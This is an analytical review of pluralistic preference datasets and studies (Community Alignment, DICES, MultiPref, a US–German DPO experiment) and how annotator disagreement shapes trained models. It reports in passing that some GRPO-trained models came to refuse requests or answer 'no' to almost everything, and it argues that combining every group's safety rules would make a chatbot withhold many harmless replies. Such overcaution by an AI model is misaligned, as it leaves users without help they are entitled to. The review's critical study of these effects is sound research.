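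Zhang and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling, in which having one response in a set makes similar responses less likely to appear in it. They do this with a prompt: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in a single output, so each response can depend on the ones before it. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%, although the prompt doesn't mention religion, security or any other specific value.

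GPT-4o's answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. With temperature sampling, all four answers began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With negatively-correlated sampling, one welcomed a break, one offered to talk through the unfinished task, one suggested trying five minutes of work first, and one said that life isn't all about productivity. An annotator's choice among the second set reveals something about how they think a chatbot should treat procrastination.

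*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) offers some independent support for generating responses together. It compared independent sampling with two alternatives: asking for all the responses in one pass, and asking for them one at a time while showing the model its earlier ones. With matched budgets, both alternatives gave more varied responses of similar quality. But the paper measured variety in wording and in the models' reasoning steps, which needn't mean variety in values.

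*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) objects that a request for "diverse" responses doesn't specify what diversity means for the task. For creative writing, it instead asks the model to vary features such as tone, genre and point of view. The objection partly applies to preference data too. A model asked for diverse values will vary whatever it associates with that phrase, so a developer who wants to learn how cautious people think medical advice should be may need to ask for responses that vary in caution.

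### What models could learn from each set

The training experiment tested whether the choice of candidate responses affects what a model can learn. A short calculation shows why it should. Write the reward that a person gives a response as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + a·t(y),

where t(y) is 1 if the response is religious and 0 if it isn't, a is how much the person likes religious responses, and q covers everything else. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference

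r(x, A) − r(x, B) = q(x, A) − q(x, B) + a·[t(A) − t(B)].

If neither response is religious, the last term is zero, so a has no effect on the choice. A devout person with a = 3 and an atheist with a = −3 would then choose the same way if they agreed about everything else. Even if a developer recruited a million people from every country, they couldn't learn anything about a from these choices.

To see how much this matters with real chatbot responses, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM. They picked it because its participants were diverse and many of its conversations concerned values, so a failure to learn about values would be hard to blame on the annotators or topics. They used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing, with three sets of candidate responses:

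- responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated independently at a temperature of one;
- PRISM's original responses, which 21 models generated independently at a temperature of one;
- responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated together, with negatively-correlated sampling.

The researchers discarded PRISM's human ratings and had GPT-4o compare the responses to each prompt in pairs, marking the one that better expressed a given value. They did this separately for traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression values. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o scored 85.8% for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78.3% for survival versus self-expression values, with half credit when it confused a tie with a preference.

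The team then tried four ways of teaching each value to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The first, prompt steering, put ten examples of preferred responses in the prompt, with no further training. The second was supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The other two started from that fine-tuned model and added either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For GRPO, the judge compared the model's new answers with responses from the dataset and turned the results into rewards.

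Finally, the same judge compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the training didn't shift the model towards the chosen value. The table gives the win rates for DPO, with the smaller model first.

| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, negatively-correlated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
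| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

Across the three methods that involved training, win rates ranged from 43% to 68% with independent responses. With negatively-correlated responses, most fell between about 70% and 90%. Drawing on 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for varied responses. Using many models evidently doesn't guarantee varied responses when they all tend to answer the same way.

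Zhang and colleagues' summary describes an improvement across every method and value, but the results are slightly less uniform. Negatively-correlated responses did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, where they did worse (43%) than the original PRISM responses (49%). The gains for secular-rational values were modest, with win rates of 55–70% after training. The original models already gave secular answers, which may have left little room to change, but this can't be the whole explanation because they also leaned towards self-expression, which DPO taught very effectively.

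The GRPO results are weaker evidence than the DPO results because the training settings varied. With independent responses, some models ended up refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often used a stronger penalty for drifting from the earlier model. A stronger penalty by itself pushes the win rate towards 50%, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. For traditional values, the penalty was the same for both sets of responses from a single Llama model, and the smaller model's win rate was 51% with independent responses and 83% with negatively-correlated ones.

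GPT-4o both chose the labels and scored the results, so the experiment tests the candidate responses rather than any population's preferences. Using the same judge for both rules out disagreement between annotators and evaluator as the reason a model failed to learn the judge's standard. An 81% win rate for traditional values shows that the model learned what GPT-4o treats as traditional, not that religious people in Brazil, for example, would like its answers.

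A model might also satisfy the judge by announcing a point of view without giving noticeably different advice, which may explain some of the higher win rates. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, one model adapted towards secular-rational values opened with "From a scientific perspective", and another with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". The researchers seem to have noticed such phrases in the candidate responses, because in the prompt they later used for Community Alignment, they instructed the model to leave out phrases like "From Y perspective".

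### The dataset and its paid annotators

For Community Alignment itself, a data-labelling company hired people in the same five countries and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. These participants made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. The first wave ran in April and May 2025. A second wave, in September and October, targeted groups underrepresented in the first. An earlier version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports almost 200,000 comparisons, a figure some sources still cite.

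The typical annotator completed 26 conversations of two to four turns and made 67 comparisons, so each comparison seems to be one choice among four responses. Each choice can therefore supply up to three pairs for DPO, with the chosen response preferred to each of the others. Annotators were told to follow their own opinions and not to guess what the company or anyone else would value. They also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

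Annotators began with prompts the researchers had prepared and then wrote their own about something important to them, such as work, religion or politics. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the responses. In the first turn, it generated three together and added its default answer, and in later turns it generated all four together. Generating responses together should make many more preferences measurable than four default answers would, but the dataset still can't reveal a preference for a kind of answer the model never produces.

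The researchers wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI, which is a different target from YouGov's samples of the adult population. They had trouble reaching it. People over 55 struggled with the labelling software and often needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. To compensate, the team selected a balanced subset in each country:

| Country | All annotators | Balanced subset |
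|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 775 |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 |
| United States | 672 | 350 |
| Italy | 531 | 290 |
| France | 505 | 225 |
| Total | 3,603 | 2,215 |

These subsets are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Each group's share is within five percentage points of the target, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, where it is within ten. The full set of 3,603 annotators isn't balanced this way, so the subsets are a better starting point for comparing demographic groups.

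Even the subsets aren't balanced on education or political views. About three-quarters of the American subset had completed a post-secondary qualification. All annotators also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company used the written explanations to check the quality of their work. A Hindi speaker who knew no English could take part in the YouGov survey but not in Community Alignment. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

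The paper also leaves training models on these annotators' choices to later work. The training experiment gives good reason to expect that such models could learn more varied preferences, but its labels came from a judge that applied one value consistently. Human annotators weigh values against accuracy, length and tone, and sometimes change their minds, so the gains from their choices may well be smaller.

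### Several annotators for the same prompt

At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, unlike in PRISM. Ten annotators also reveal disagreement more reliably than a handful. Suppose 60% of a population prefers one of two responses. Four randomly chosen annotators would all agree 16% of the time, making the choice look uncontroversial. Ten would all agree less than 1% of the time. Ten is still too few to measure the size of a majority on a single prompt, because the standard error is about 15 percentage points. Researchers would need to combine many prompts to compare groups.

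The overlap comes from the prepared prompts, which the researchers had Llama write with instructions to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. The subjects most likely to divide people therefore appear mainly in prompts that annotators wrote themselves, which other annotators usually didn't judge. Annotators in different countries also mostly read responses in different languages, so an apparent difference between French and Brazilian preferences could come from the wording.

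Community Alignment may be the first open dataset to have ten or more people from several countries judge general chatbot responses on this scale. Zhang and colleagues make a broader claim, that it is the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompt, apart from DICES, which they set aside because it deals only with safety. But in *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already released individual labels from two general preference datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. *Diverging Preferences* also cites a 2023 dataset with multiple judgments.

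Community Alignment covers only five countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covers 92 by turning answers from the Integrated Values Survey into synthetic preference data set in realistic scenarios. This is a practical way to include countries where nobody has collected chatbot preferences. But the survey's respondents answered questions about their values and never compared the responses in the dataset. In the YouGov survey, people chose between answers to everyday prompts, and their choices hardly differed between countries on the value dimensions that separate countries in such questionnaires. PLURAL's labels could therefore exaggerate how much people in different countries disagree about ordinary chatbot answers.

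## The same answers rated by different social groups: DICES and a US–German experiment

When every group rates the same prompts and responses, differences in the text can't explain a gap between groups, as they could in PRISM and much of Community Alignment. One group may value different things, but it may also have read the instructions differently, used the rating scale more generously or included more careless raters. The gap may also be due to chance, especially when a group has only about twenty members.

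### How DICES collected its ratings

DICES is a collection of safety ratings that Google researchers and two university colleagues built to compare social groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) took its conversations from a pool of about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters read up to five turns and judged the chatbot's last reply. The provocations didn't always work, and experts classed more than 40% of the conversations in the smaller of the two sets as benign, most of them banter.

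The larger set, DICES-990, has 990 conversations rated by 173 people from the United States and India. Each person rated only some of the conversations, and each conversation has about 70 ratings. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, reproduces one of the items. In it, a user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason, with "unsure" as a third option.

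The smaller set, DICES-350, is better for comparing groups because all 123 of its American raters judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for ten people in each of the 12 combinations of three age bands and four ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. Ages were less balanced, with 49 raters from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

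Each rater answered 16 safety questions about every conversation:

- eight on harmful content;
- four on unfair bias;
- one on misinformation;
- one on taking sides in politics or on a controversial topic;
- two on breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand or celebrity.

A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so the verdict was very sensitive to how readily a person answered "yes". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Someone who ticked "yes" by mistake 2.5% of the time, independently on each of the 16 questions, would call a third of all conversations unsafe through these mistakes alone (1 − 0.975¹⁶ = 0.33). Real mistakes probably cluster, so the effect would be smaller, but a group could still look more safety-conscious because a few of its members readily answered "yes". In a group of 23, one person who called everything unsafe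 would raise the group's share of "unsafe" verdicts by about three percentage points.

DICES shows how far groups differ in the judgements that safety preference data rely on. You can't train a Bradley–Terry reward model on it directly, because it has one reply per conversation and no comparisons.

### Group differences in DICES

Aroyo and colleagues compared how much the members of each ethnic group agreed with one another, and the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed significantly more than the others on inter-rater reliability, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose their group's most popular answer. Both results can hold because, if nearly everyone in a group answers "safe" to nearly everything, the most popular answer gets a large share even though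 the group isn't reliably telling safe conversations from unsafe ones.

Google's trust and safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations in DICES-350. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Some of this difference comes from majority voting. If a third of raters called each conversation unsafe, the majority verdict would still be "safe" for all of them.

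Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find out what the raters were objecting to. They made a list of concepts, such as "false factual claims presented as true" or "model: changing the subject", and had a language model mark which were present in each conversation. They fitted a set of rules to each rater's verdicts. A rule applies when all of its one or more concepts are present, and the fitted model predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies. To compare two raters, they looked for rules that appeared in only one rater's set.

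They first tested the method on a case with a known answer by having GPT-4o label data once as if weapons were acceptable and once as if drugs were. The rules recovered the difference. On DICES-350, the rules showed that some raters had misunderstood the task, because they called a conversation unsafe when the user behaved badly, even though the chatbot responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such replies safe, but the instructions didn't specify how to rate them. So a good deal of the disagreement in DICES may have little to do with values, and clearer instructions might remove it.

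Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the majority verdict within each social group. When one user claimed that the Earth is flat, the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most millennial raters called this unsafe, while raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called that unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less called it safe.

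These examples are plausible but don't establish much about millennials or graduates. If 15 of 28 millennials object to a conversation and 13 of 27 older raters do, the groups differ by only five percentage points but get opposite labels, because the rules are fitted to each group's majority. A rule that requires three or four concepts at once may also describe only one of the 350 conversations. Oesterling and colleagues checked whether a group's distinctive rules applied to conversations that it called unsafe and another group didn't. The rules often did, though those that distinguished white raters were mostly different ways of flagging conversations that both groups had flagged. The analysis also seems to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that demographic identity causes the differences.

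### Whether demographics predict ratings

Knowing someone's social group turns out to say very little about how that person will rate a particular text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed DICES and two datasets of offensiveness ratings, D3CODE and POPQUORN. They split each rating into three parts:

rating = average for the text + shift for the rater's demographic profile + everything else about the rater.

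In DICES, no single attribute, such as age or ethnicity, accounted for more than 1.7% of the variation between people who rated the same conversation. The highest figure in any of the three datasets was 6.2%. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was 63–71%.

Even a share as small as 1.7% can accompany a gap between groups that a developer would care about. Suppose a third of raters call a reply unsafe and there are two equally large groups. If the groups' rates are 39% and 27%, group membership explains about 1.6% of the variation (0.06² / (0.33 × 0.67)). Knowing a rater's group wouldn't help anyone guess that rater's verdict, because "safe" is the best guess in both groups. But a company with millions of users in each group would still want to know about the 12-point gap.

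Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they asked language models to predict ratings with and without the rater's profile. The profile made almost no difference to predictions of individual ratings. Models trained for the task had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over offensive and inoffensive ratings) of 58.3% without it and 58.0% with it. When the target was the average rating from everyone who rated a text, profiles reduced the mean squared error from 0.120 to 0.095, and to 0.075 when the model also had to reason about how the profile might affect the rating. They explain that individual quirks cancel out in an average. If the quirks have variance σ², they add σ² to the mean squared error in predicting one person's rating but only σ²/n in predicting the average of n people.

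Some of the gain could come from more varied answers rather than from information about the raters' groups. A model that never sees the profile may give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its predicted average is 0 or 1. If a third of raters object and it always answers "no", its squared error is 0.11. A model that answered "yes" for a random third of the raters would have almost no error, even without information about any group. Wang and colleagues report a similar effect, with profiles making the models less likely to predict that nearly everyone would agree. Giving models the wrong people's profiles would show how much of the gain comes from added variety.

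They also tested whether models could predict when a group would react to a text more or less strongly than it usually does. Models prompted to reason about the profile got the direction right more often than chance, but by less than four percentage points. Demographic information therefore seems useful for estimating how opinion is spread across a population, but a poor substitute for asking people what they think.

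### The US–German ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on one group's ratings to see whether it behaved differently, which none of the studies above did. They recruited people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a site that finds participants for research, and kept 1,095 after excluding about a quarter for inattention or rushed answers.

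The prompts concerned gender and came from collections of provocative or biased questions, such as why women in a given country are "so aggressive and stupid". The responses came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without the usual safety training. To vary the responses, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. This probably made a preference for empathy or equality much easier to measure than it would have been with five ordinary chatbot answers. The researchers selected 1,761 prompt–response pairs and translated them into German.

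Each participant rated five pairs on five scales: toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. For each scale, they said how strongly they agreed that the response had that quality. This gave 5,475 ratings per scale and 27,375 in all.

Ali and colleagues write that all participants saw the same set of pairs, but according to the supplement, each person rated five pairs drawn at random. The groups therefore shared a pool of pairs, but each participant rated only part of it, whereas every DICES-350 rater rated every item. The average pair had 3.1 raters. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings per scale, so at least 61% of the pairs had no Black rater. Random assignment still prevents any group from systematically receiving worse responses, but it leaves much more room for chance differences in what each group rated.

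The team estimated group differences with an ordinal regression, which suits ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between them. After merging the five points into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", they fitted a model that can be written as

log [P(rating above k) / P(rating at or below k)] = α_k + β·(group) + u(participant) + v(context).

The term α_k sets how common each rating is, u allows for people who rate everything high or low, and v allows for differences between contexts. Elsewhere in the paper, "context" refers to the five instructions given to the model, so v may not adjust for the individual pair. The coefficient β is the difference between groups, and exp(β) is an odds ratio.

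Ali and colleagues report these odds ratios as if they were percentage differences in the ratings. They write in the abstract that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but the odds ratio in the supplement is 0.821. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would. They also write that Black participants rated responses "44% higher" on emotional awareness than white participants did, but the odds ratio is 1.436. If 30% of white participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 38% of Black participants would.

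The paper is also inconsistent about one figure, though the difference is too small to matter much. The abstract and discussion give 27.9% for how much higher conservatives rated emotional awareness than liberals did, but the results section gives 27.9% for sensitivity and 27% for emotional awareness. The odds ratios in the supplement, 1.279 for sensitivity and 1.271 for emotional awareness, match the results section.

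Country had no significant effect on any of the five scales, though comparing two wealthy Western countries is a weak test of national differences. Choices also barely differed between countries in the YouGov survey for Community Alignment.

Of the 70 group comparisons in the regressions, seven were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, but three of the seven clearly remain significant under a strict correction for the number of comparisons (p below about 0.0007): Black participants rated sensitivity higher, men rated bias lower, and people aged 51–60 rated helpfulness lower. Ali and colleagues built their training experiment on three others, with p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.010.

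### From ratings to trained models

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected response, but the participants had rated responses one at a time. According to the supplement, the response that participants rated higher on the chosen scale was treated as preferred and the lower-rated one as rejected. For toxicity the order must have been reversed, since training made the models less toxic.

This conversion can make differences between raters look like differences between responses. Each participant rated only five of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, so hardly anyone would have seen two responses to the same prompt. Even if the pool had included five responses to every prompt, only about 2% of participants would have seen two. If both responses in a training pair answered the same prompt, as DPO normally requires, most comparisons must have been between different people's ratings. If a generous rater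 gives a mediocre response 4 and a strict rater gives a better one 3, the training pair favours the worse response, although neither person would have preferred it.

The researchers trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. They did this with seven base models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" or otherwise modified not to refuse requests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers, from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. The researchers averaged the results over the seven base models, giving more weight to more precise results.

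| Ratings used for training | Score compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware. That isn't trivial, because training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083 over the untrained models. But training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which wasn't significantly less. The score may therefore reflect generally politer answers more than anything specific to the emotional-awareness ratings.

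### Higher ratings, lower scores

Conservative and Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, yet the models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues attribute the effects to fundamental differences in how groups evaluate harm and emotional quality, but this doesn't explain the reversal.

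The reversal is less strange than it looks, because DPO learns from the order of two responses and not from how high the ratings are. Write group g's rating of response y as

R_g(y) = a_g + b_g·s(y) + e,

where s(y) is how emotionally aware the judge would consider the response, a_g is the group's general generosity, b_g is how strongly its ratings follow the judge's standard, and e is everything else. The difference between two responses is

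R_g(A) − R_g(B) = b_g·[s(A) − s(B)] + e_A − e_B.

Training pairs record only which response a group rated higher. If liberals give two responses 4 and 2, and conservatives give them 5 and 3, both groups produce the same training pair. The higher average ratings from conservative and Black participants are therefore no reason to expect models trained on their ratings to score higher.

A smaller b or a larger e could lower the scores. Generous raters may give both a warm response and a merely polite one the top score of 5, and the model learns nothing from a tie. They may also have a different idea of emotional awareness, such as valuing frankness where GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to sympathetic phrases. Or their ratings may contain more noise. For example, if b·[s(A) − s(B)] is 1 and each rating has random error with a standard deviation of 1, 76% of comparisons match the judge's order.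 If the group's ratings spread the responses only half as far apart, 64% match, and the model learns the judge's standard more slowly.

Agreement within groups is some evidence of how noisy the ratings are. Ali and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity ratings, alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.35 among white participants, 0.44 among Black participants and 0.38 among both women and men. A value of 0.35 means that raters disagreed 65% as much as they would have if their ratings had been randomly shuffled. Ratings varied so much within each group that speaking of a single conservative or Black preference is misleading.

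The alphas are consistent with noise explaining the political contrast but not the ethnic one, since Black participants agreed with one another more than white participants did. However, these alphas are for toxicity ratings, while both contrasts used ratings of emotional awareness. The alpha for Black participants is also uncertain, because only about 100 pairs had two or more Black raters if their 690 ratings were spread randomly over the pool.

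### A missing control and a single judge

Two samples of raters would produce somewhat different models even if both came from the same group. To attribute a gap of 0.046 to ethnicity, one needs to know how large a gap the same procedure finds between two random sets of participants. The overview of experiments in Ali and colleagues' supplement does not list such a control. The main text cites another part of the supplement for robustness checks, but that part contains only scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

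Using seven base models doesn't make up for this, because in each comparison all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. If the Black participants happened to get less informative pairs, or a few careless people ended up in the conservative sample, all seven would be affected in the same way. The p-values of 0.001 to 0.010 show that the gap would probably reappear with another base model, but not that it would reappear with other liberals and conservatives.

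The training sets the researchers made from these ratings also differed in which responses they contained. Each ethnic group gave 690 ratings spread over 1,761 pairs, so only about a third of the responses that one group rated would have been in the other group's data. This largely removed the main advantage of using identical items, that only the labels can vary. The researchers could have kept it by having both groups rate every response used for training.

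The MMLU scores suggest that incidental differences between training sets affected the models. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, scored from 51.4% to 61.4% depending on which ratings it was trained on, although none of the ratings concerned general knowledge. It scored 61.4% after training on white participants' ratings and 58.8% after training on Black participants'. With 1,000 questions, a gap of 2.6 points could be due to chance, but the full ten-point range is too wide for chance to explain.

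Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could also distort the comparison. Two human experts scored 50 responses, and their agreement with the judge averaged 85%. If the judge is wrong 15% of the time, equally often for both models, its errors would shrink a real gap but not create one. For example, a true difference of 0.07 would appear as 0.049. But if its scores for emotional awareness are closer to those of liberal or white raters, it would give lower scores to a model that had accurately learned what conservative or Black raters wanted. The overall agreement rate can't rule out this bias.

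In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared labels from four Qwen and Llama models with human ratings of hate speech and other harmful content. They found that the models agreed less with some demographic groups than with others, but they didn't test GPT-4o-mini. The obvious remedy is to have people from each group rate the trained models' answers. Conservative participants might well find the model trained on conservative ratings more emotionally aware, which would reverse the meaning of Ali and colleagues' result.

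Ali and colleagues conclude that models reliably encode the preferences of the group they learn from. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that models trained on different sets of ratings behave measurably differently. The gender result is the least puzzling, because men rated responses as less toxic and the models trained on their ratings were more toxic. But this comparison also lacks the random control, and if men were more lenient in general, that leniency would cancel out in the training pairs, just as generosity does.

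### Keeping, averaging or outvoting disagreement

How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used. Participants gave the same response different ratings in about 85% of cases, though this counts even a 4 and a 5 as different. The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into training data in five ways and compared the resulting models with the untrained ones.

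| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than training on the majority vote, a 53% larger reduction. The gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings was less than half as large, at 0.035. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement among raters contains information about safety, and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority views.

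The other rows of the table suggest a simpler reason, which is the loss of data. Averaging leaves one number per response and so removes any record of dissent, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating. Picking one rater at random preserves minority opinions in roughly their original proportion, but it keeps only 1,761 of the 5,475 ratings, and it did badly. Requiring unanimity loses even more, leaving about 260 responses, or 15%.

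Majority voting probably did poorly because three people often fail to form a majority on a five-point scale. If they give 1, 3 and 5, no rating is most common, and the researchers' rule picks one of the three at random. With two raters, every disagreement is a tie. Three people choosing at random would all differ 48% of the time. Real ratings cluster more than that, but majority voting must often have amounted to picking a rater at random, and the two methods gave nearly the same results. Averaging 1, 3 and 5 gives 3, which takes all three ratings into account. The experiment is good evidence against taking majority votes among three people on a five-point scale, but much weaker evidence against taking a majority vote among 104 raters choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", as in DICES.

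A comparison of rating scales fits this reading. The team converted the five-point ratings to three points and then to two, dropping neutral ratings from the two-point version. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest handling disagreement in a way that does protect minorities, by adding each underrepresented group's distinctive rules to the rules fitted to the majority. A reply then counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it, so every added group increases the number of replies counted as unsafe. If five groups each flagged a different 4% of the replies that the majority accepts, a chatbot following the combined rules would withhold 20% of them, including many that most people in every group consider harmless.

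## Experts and professionals as annotators

Google's safety experts and the crowd of DICES raters disagreed on a third of the conversations they both rated. Which set of labels a developer should train on depends on what the annotators are judging. A pharmacist, for example, is better than most people at spotting a wrong dose, but has no special insight into whether a chatbot should sound cheerful.

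### MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers labelled each pair. Each annotator said whether one response was clearly better, slightly better or tied with the other. They also compared the responses separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) counts 227 annotators, or about 184 labels each, while *Diverging Preferences* counts 189.

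*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested MultiPref's assumption that annotators within each group don't vary, and found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. The crowdworkers were probably about as consistent. On 2,885 pairs, or 27.6% of the dataset, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers therefore agreed with each other on about 55% of the pairs that the experts agreed on (0.276 / 0.499). Those pairs were probably easier than average, so the crowdworkers' overall agreement was probably somewhat lower and closer to the experts'.

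The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels to 23.6% of these 2,885 pairs. In most of these cases, one group declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, or about 265. This figure is hard to extend to the rest of the dataset, because a group whose two members disagree has no majority. If such splits count as ties, the groups pick opposite winners on 2.5% of all pairs. Under the rule Jha used for ranking models, which resolved many splits in favour of whichever response was listed first, the figure is 29.8%.

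Even the 9.2% doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because people from the same group would also disagree sometimes. Suppose everyone, expert or not, picks the better response 82% of the time and nobody declares a tie. If two annotators agree with each other, and two others also agree with each other, the chance that they have picked opposite winners is

2 × 0.82² × 0.18² / (0.82² + 0.18²)² ≈ 0.09.

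Chance alone could therefore produce a figure like Jha's. He doesn't report a simple control, which would be to regroup the four annotators into two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and repeat the calculation. But he made a similar comparison on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, between the benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited. These groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items, almost the same rate, although neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers.

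Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two chatbots being compared were close in quality as when they were far apart. He didn't separate technical prompts from everyday ones, which would have been more informative. MultiPref includes questions such as whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, where a graduate degree seems unlikely to help. If experts are much better than crowdworkers at judging medical or legal answers, averaging over the whole dataset could hide the difference.

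### What the experts' labels change

Experts' and crowdworkers' labels put the six chatbots in MultiPref, which are now old, in the same order. Jha argues that developers can't use a stable ranking as evidence that the choice of annotators doesn't matter. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the chatbots' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Neighbours in the ranking were 0.8 to 11.1 points apart, and the closest two had a 38% chance of swapping places.

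When Jha resampled the data, at least one chatbot changed position 28% of the time. He estimates that this would rise to 86% with ten chatbots spread evenly over the same range of win rates, and to almost 100% with twenty. These estimates assume that switching groups affects each chatbot independently, which he could check on only six chatbots. Still, it makes sense that positions would change more often when win rates are closer together.

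A reward model learns from individual pairs, so disagreements that cancel out in a ranking could still affect it. Jha suspects that they do but didn't train any reward models. Kaufmann and colleagues did train reward models on MultiPref, but they mixed the groups by drawing one of the four labels at random for each pair. They then tried to improve on the standard Bradley–Terry loss by using the agreement among all four annotators. A clear preference for the response marked as chosen counts as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0, with minus signs for preferences the other way. If two annotators clearly prefer the chosen response, one slightly prefers it and one slightly prefers the other, the agreement is

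(1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the reward model to score two responses further apart when annotators agreed more. This raised its average score on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, from 52.6 to 55.6. With random numbers in place of agreement, the score fell to 47.7, so the gain came from the annotators, not just the training method. However, the standard model used only one label per pair, while the agreement scores used four. The experiment therefore gives good reason to collect several labels per pair, but it doesn't show whether experts should provide them.

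Expertise also matters when developers replace people with AI feedback. Jha asked three open models (two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family) to judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs each. Each model matched the crowdworkers' majority label more often than the experts' on pairs where it gave the same verdict whichever response came first. The gap was 6.9 percentage points for one Qwen model (53.8% against 46.9%), 5.2 for the other and 3.7 for Gemma. He speculates that these models learned from crowdworkers' preferences, but he had no information about their training data.

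I wouldn't put much weight on a gap this small.

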